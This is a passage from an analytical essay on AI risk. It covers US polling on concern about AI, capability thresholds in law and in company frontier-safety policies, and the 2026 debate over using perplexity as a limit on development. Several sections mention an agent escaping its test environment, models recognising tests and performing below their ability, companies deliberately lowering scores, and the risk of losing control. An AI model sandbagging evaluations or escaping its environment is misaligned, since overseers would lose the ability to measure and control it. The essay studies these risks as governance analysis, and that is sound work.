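The longest consistent record comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had introduced millions of people to AI, and has since been 51%, 50% and 52%. METR's measured horizon grew roughly 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, but overall concern in Pew's surveys did not change over about the same period.

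This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a rising curve steadily raises public alarm, and the one large jump looks more like a response to a product. But although the total stayed flat, concern moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. The young adults are the best example in these surveys of concern building year by year, as Grace would expect. The reason is more likely to be jobs than task horizons, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

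The share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their job obsolete also rose, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, according to the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Better models, news of layoffs or people's own experience with AI at work could explain the rise, but the poll can't separate these causes.

The events of the summer had surprisingly little effect on whether Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that it would. In September, after the Hugging Face incident and the public warnings from AI companies' staff, 53% did, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People may reasonably think that rogue agents are dangerous without expecting to meet one in daily life. When Quinnipiac asked directly about human survival, 73% were very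 or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it.

That figure can't be compared with earlier polls on extinction because the wording differs too much. YouGov has asked whether people are concerned that AI *will* end the human race, which is a stronger claim. In an early YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. AI had improved a good deal in the meantime, so the drop is hard to explain if people were responding to the trend. YouGov (2025) found that concern rose again after March 2025. METR published its chart that same month, but there is no evidence that many respondents had heard of it.

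A September 2026 poll, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), came soon after the incident, the staff warnings and OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, so the rise in concern can't be credited to any one of them. Concern also differed by party, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Grace notes that worrying about climate change became expected on the left without becoming universal, and concern about AI could stall in the same way. However, the gap was much smaller in Pew's survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

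The overall direction of opinion depends less on how questions are worded. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out polls of volunteers. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's, the ratio of concerned to excited people was about two to one in 2021 and is now more than five to one. The change in the ratio since 2023 comes mostly from a drop in the share who are mainly excited, from 10% to 9%, while the share who are mainly concerned stayed at 52%.

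But people can worry about AI without making it a priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. The title goes too far, because people can care about a danger and still rank the cost of living and health care above it, especially if the danger has no date. Still, a crowd with high thresholds would give poll results like these. The pollsters suspected that it would take a crisis to change voters' priorities.

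Polls might lower the thresholds themselves. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A politician who privately agreed but feared looking hysterical could learn from this poll, but not from METR's chart, that most voters agreed too. The effect may be small, since similar information had little effect on donations in Tiede's climate study.

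### Yudkowsky's last years

Yudkowsky acknowledged that alarm might grow until it was respectable to say AGI was ten years away, but he expected prominent people to keep disagreeing and some experts to keep saying it was far off.

The first part fits 2026 well, and may even have been too cautious, since nobody had to pretend that AGI was ten years away to be taken seriously. Senators listened to a forecaster give even odds of automated AI research within about two years, and METR's president opened his testimony by noting the recent rise in interest and concern.

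The disagreement has also continued. Naam published his attack on METR's chart on 21 November, the day after METR's update and the announcement of the Riemann proof. A day later, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cited both the task-horizon trend and the proof in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He thought the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century, but remained sceptical that superintelligence would arrive within a few years and rapidly transform the world. He lists Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who share that scepticism.

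The third prediction holds only in a weaker form. Williams's sceptics expect AI to improve more slowly and unevenly, and to change the world more gradually, than people like Kokotajlo think. In his view, the strongest sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction of change. The panel that Yudkowsky questioned, by contrast, agreed that AGI was very distant. Sceptical forecasters have also sometimes badly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

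These checks are weaker than they sound. The predictions are about the last years before AGI, so if AGI is still twenty years away in 2026, they haven't been tested yet. Continued disagreement was also a safe prediction, since prominent people disagree about nearly every large political question. A better test is whether it is still embarrassing to be alarmed. The Senate hearing suggests that it is much less embarrassing than it was in 2017. But Williams still calls people who expect superintelligence soon "crazy", though affectionately, in an essay that concedes they may be right.

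On the evidence so far, Grace was right that concern would build without an alarm, and Yudkowsky was right that this concern would not settle the argument. Kokotajlo told the senators that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who each run an AI company, had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not meaningfully done so. If each of them would slow down only after one of the others had, nobody would go first, and all three could become much more worried without slowing down.

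## Agreeing in advance which point on a curve calls for action

If the three chief executives agreed now to slow down at the same point, none of them would have to go first. No point on a smooth curve stands out as the time to act, but they could pick one, write down what each company must do when a model reaches it, and sign the agreement before any model does. A point with a duty attached is called a capability threshold.

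Agreeing on a threshold in advance settles when to act, which the curve alone does not. If one legislator wants a law to take effect when models reach a task horizon of 32 hours and another wants the same law at 64, they could settle on 45 while models are still at one hour and neither gives up much by compromising.

An agreed threshold also helps with lead time, because people can do the slow work before any model gets there. Suppose that two and a half of the licensing law's three years go on drafting and argument, and that companies then need six months to comply. A law that parliament passes early, to take effect at a threshold, needs only those six months of notice. If *H* is the task horizon at which the danger begins, *L* the notice needed and *d* the doubling time, the threshold should be no higher than

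*T* = *H* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

If danger begins at a task horizon of one working month (167 hours) and the horizon doubles every 130.8 days, *T* is about 64 hours. Any delay in announcing the result has to be added to *L*. The public waited sixteen weeks to learn that Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold. A delay of that length lowers *T* to 35 hours, which is below the level of about 40 hours reported in November.

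An agreement helps less with shared belief. If it is public, everyone knows what everyone else has promised, and people who were waiting for each other can wait for the same number instead. Voters may also notice a yes-or-no line more easily than a slope, as people did with the freezing lake. But each company still has to believe that its rivals will keep the promise once it becomes expensive and admit when a model has reached the number.

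### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly attached duties to training compute, which a developer can calculate without testing what a model can do. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate models itself and change the threshold.

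California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

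Developers have passed both thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used fifty times as much compute as the European threshold and five times as much as the American one. No developer had to stop or slow down, because the thresholds only determine who must test and report.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) objects that laws on frontier AI largely assume that larger pretraining runs produce more capable models, while companies are turning to methods such as reasoning at the time of use. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The trend since 2024 supports this objection, because capabilities sped up while compute kept growing at its old rate. California meets part of the objection by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions.

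In its March 2025 comment to the US government, METR sensibly suggested using two kinds of threshold. Developers would report training runs and accept outside oversight of their safety plans above a threshold of scale, and would have to provide stronger security and other protections above a threshold of capability. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but an unnecessary report burdens developers much less than an unnecessary halt.

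### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies tie their promises to what a model can do. Each has several capability thresholds, including some for biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them for cyberattacks. The thresholds for AI research matter most to anyone relying on a trend, because AI that speeds up research causes models to reach the other thresholds sooner than forecast.

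| Company and version | Threshold for AI research | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in key fields | Public assessment of the risk and the safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
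| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, or can replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |

Each company's leadership decides whether a model has crossed its threshold, and outsiders can't look up the answer. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a doubling in the pace of progress, and also that AI caused the acceleration. The best ECI scores have risen more than twice as fast since the first reasoning models as before, but that alone doesn't meet the causal requirement. Google's steady internal index is some evidence that its models had not crossed the threshold by October 2026.

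Anthropic has rewritten its policy more than once. An earlier version included a test of whether AI could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The February version replaced that test and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop by itself.

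The first test of the new policy went badly. Anthropic reported in February that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly broad questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

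By August the answer was less clear. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR judged that the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

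An early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low, since that is when a warning is useful. The failure is that nobody could say for certain whether the threshold had been crossed.

### The argument over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure with an exact definition. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

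*loss* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*, and *perplexity* = *e*^*loss*.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers measure it after pretraining, on text the model has not seen.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's central passage. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, which is the same as better prediction. He concludes that perplexity could serve as a shared measure of general intelligence, regardless of how much of the research AI is doing. He expects more transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit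 and better at recognising tests. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

Yudkowsky responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the vertical axis (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is the same problem as not knowing which task horizon corresponds to AGI. It is a bigger problem for making a forecast than for setting a limit, because developers don't need to know what the next ability will be to agree not to create it before they can monitor it.

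A larger weakness is that a limit on perplexity alone would have given no warning while METR's measured time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 214 minutes with GPT-5. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart, and that the big improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during those years and may not have corrected for it. The company also admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

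In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

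They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They write that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped its test environment. But they don't propose a first limit, name anyone to check it, or explain what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, but a limit that loosens only when safeguards improve could still bind a company, as long as someone else judges the safeguards.

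Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The details are in 凤凰网's Chinese news report on his post, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan's best argument is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to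 produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that. He wrote of "other measurements" and himself listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last three are closer to the danger than loss is, but much harder to measure. Research acceleration also takes longer to measure, and METR spent eleven weeks on it at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

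Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had judged the proposal more favourably in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that developers discover but don't use while the limit holds. If the limit then loosened, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump close to where they would have been without it. They still favour the limit because it would give people more time and a standard to improve. An incomplete standard does harm mainly if it displaces a better one, and no better one is in force.

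Companies would also have to measure perplexity the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same page. If one splits the page into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,350, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.67, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.70 and has to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think that an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

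### When the threshold moves

Gradual progress makes it easy to justify moving a threshold, because the model that reaches it looks much like its harmless predecessor. Whoever has to act can sincerely say that the number was too low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously risky model that stays below the threshold. In both cases the company would be acting on its own judgement and the threshold would add little, which supports his view that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

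Competition gives companies another reason to relax their commitments. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can then point to the least careful one to justify relaxing its own requirements, so one company's low standards can weaken the promises that the others made separately.

Some thresholds should move, because the people who chose them were guessing. The best approach is therefore to agree on how a threshold can change as well as where it is. If any loosening took effect only after a year, or nearly three doublings at 130.8 days each, nobody could use it to escape a threshold that a model was about to reach. A company can't bind itself firmly this way, since it can rewrite the waiting period too. A law can be more binding. For example, when the European Commission changes its compute figure,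 the European Parliament and the member states have a chance to object.

### When companies aim for a low score

Companies normally want their models to score well. But if a high score triggers expensive obligations, they have a reason to want a low one, and lowering a score on purpose is much easier than raising it.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anyone would spot this trick, but a company could also change its training objective, or add data that raises the loss in ways that are hard to undo. Even an honest auditor might not be able to tell whether such a change was cheating. A model may also detect capability tests and perform below its ability on them.

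Larsen and colleagues answer that auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They expect people to notice the worst cheating and amend the rule. This is persuasive for a rule that applies to many models over several years, but less so for the last threshold before a dangerous ability, where a company would need to cheat successfully only once. Using several measures would help, since a trick that raises a model's loss won't necessarily lower its score on practical work.

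### When the tests run out

Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, and METR was already short of long tasks. A saturated test can't show whether a model has reached a threshold beyond the test's range.

One reply is to reverse the burden of proof and treat a threshold as crossed unless the company can show that it hasn't been. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, though it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold.

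Reversing the burden of proof can trigger action much earlier. METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A legislator with a 64-hour threshold who used the upper end would have acted in February 2026. One who waited for the central estimate to reach 64 hours would have waited another ten months, at 130.8 days per doubling. If the true horizon was near the bottom of the interval, using the upper end would have brought in restrictions more than a year early. But companies would bear much of the loss from early restrictions, so they would have a good reason to pay for harder tests, which they have little reason to do under the present arrangement.

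### Who announces the crossing

The company that built a model usually knows the most about it, but also has the most to lose by announcing that the model has crossed a threshold. Outside reviewers reduce this problem, but they have mostly worked on the companies' terms. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers kept all their conclusions, but they had worked from the company's report alone. For the assessment of research acceleration, METR saw much more and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. With that disclosure, readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check it.

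METR wants the public to have a regular outside judgement instead. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, not one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. In the pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents used internally at the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about these risks.

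Assessing whole companies suits a threshold well, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. But companies joined the pilot voluntarily, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out. METR also acknowledged in June 2025 that disclosure could discourage developers from looking for risks or reveal commercial secrets. It suggested sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would protect secrets and might be enough for a regulator, but it would do less to create common knowledge.

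Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides part of what METR wants. The company reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can check these figures and report incidents. There may not be enough evaluators for this. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups are struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, or even to read all the safety claims developers make.

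Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public first, so that people can develop standards from it. Her argument is a strong objection to a threshold defined as "acceptable risk", but a much weaker one to a threshold based on something an auditor can count. Kokotajlo's proposed cap of about 10% on the share of computing power that goes to AI research is an example of the second kind, since it doesn't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is.

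In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which any promise of control needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Altman and Brockman's proposal has none of the first three, though OpenAI's September pause is a stop that the company has used. Testing matters because safeguards can fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

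McKee also examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The count may leave out rules that one party adopted and soon abandoned, so it doesn't show how often going first works. But one of McKee's measures, publishing how long it takes to build each model and how long it takes to check it, would put little burden on the first company to adopt it.
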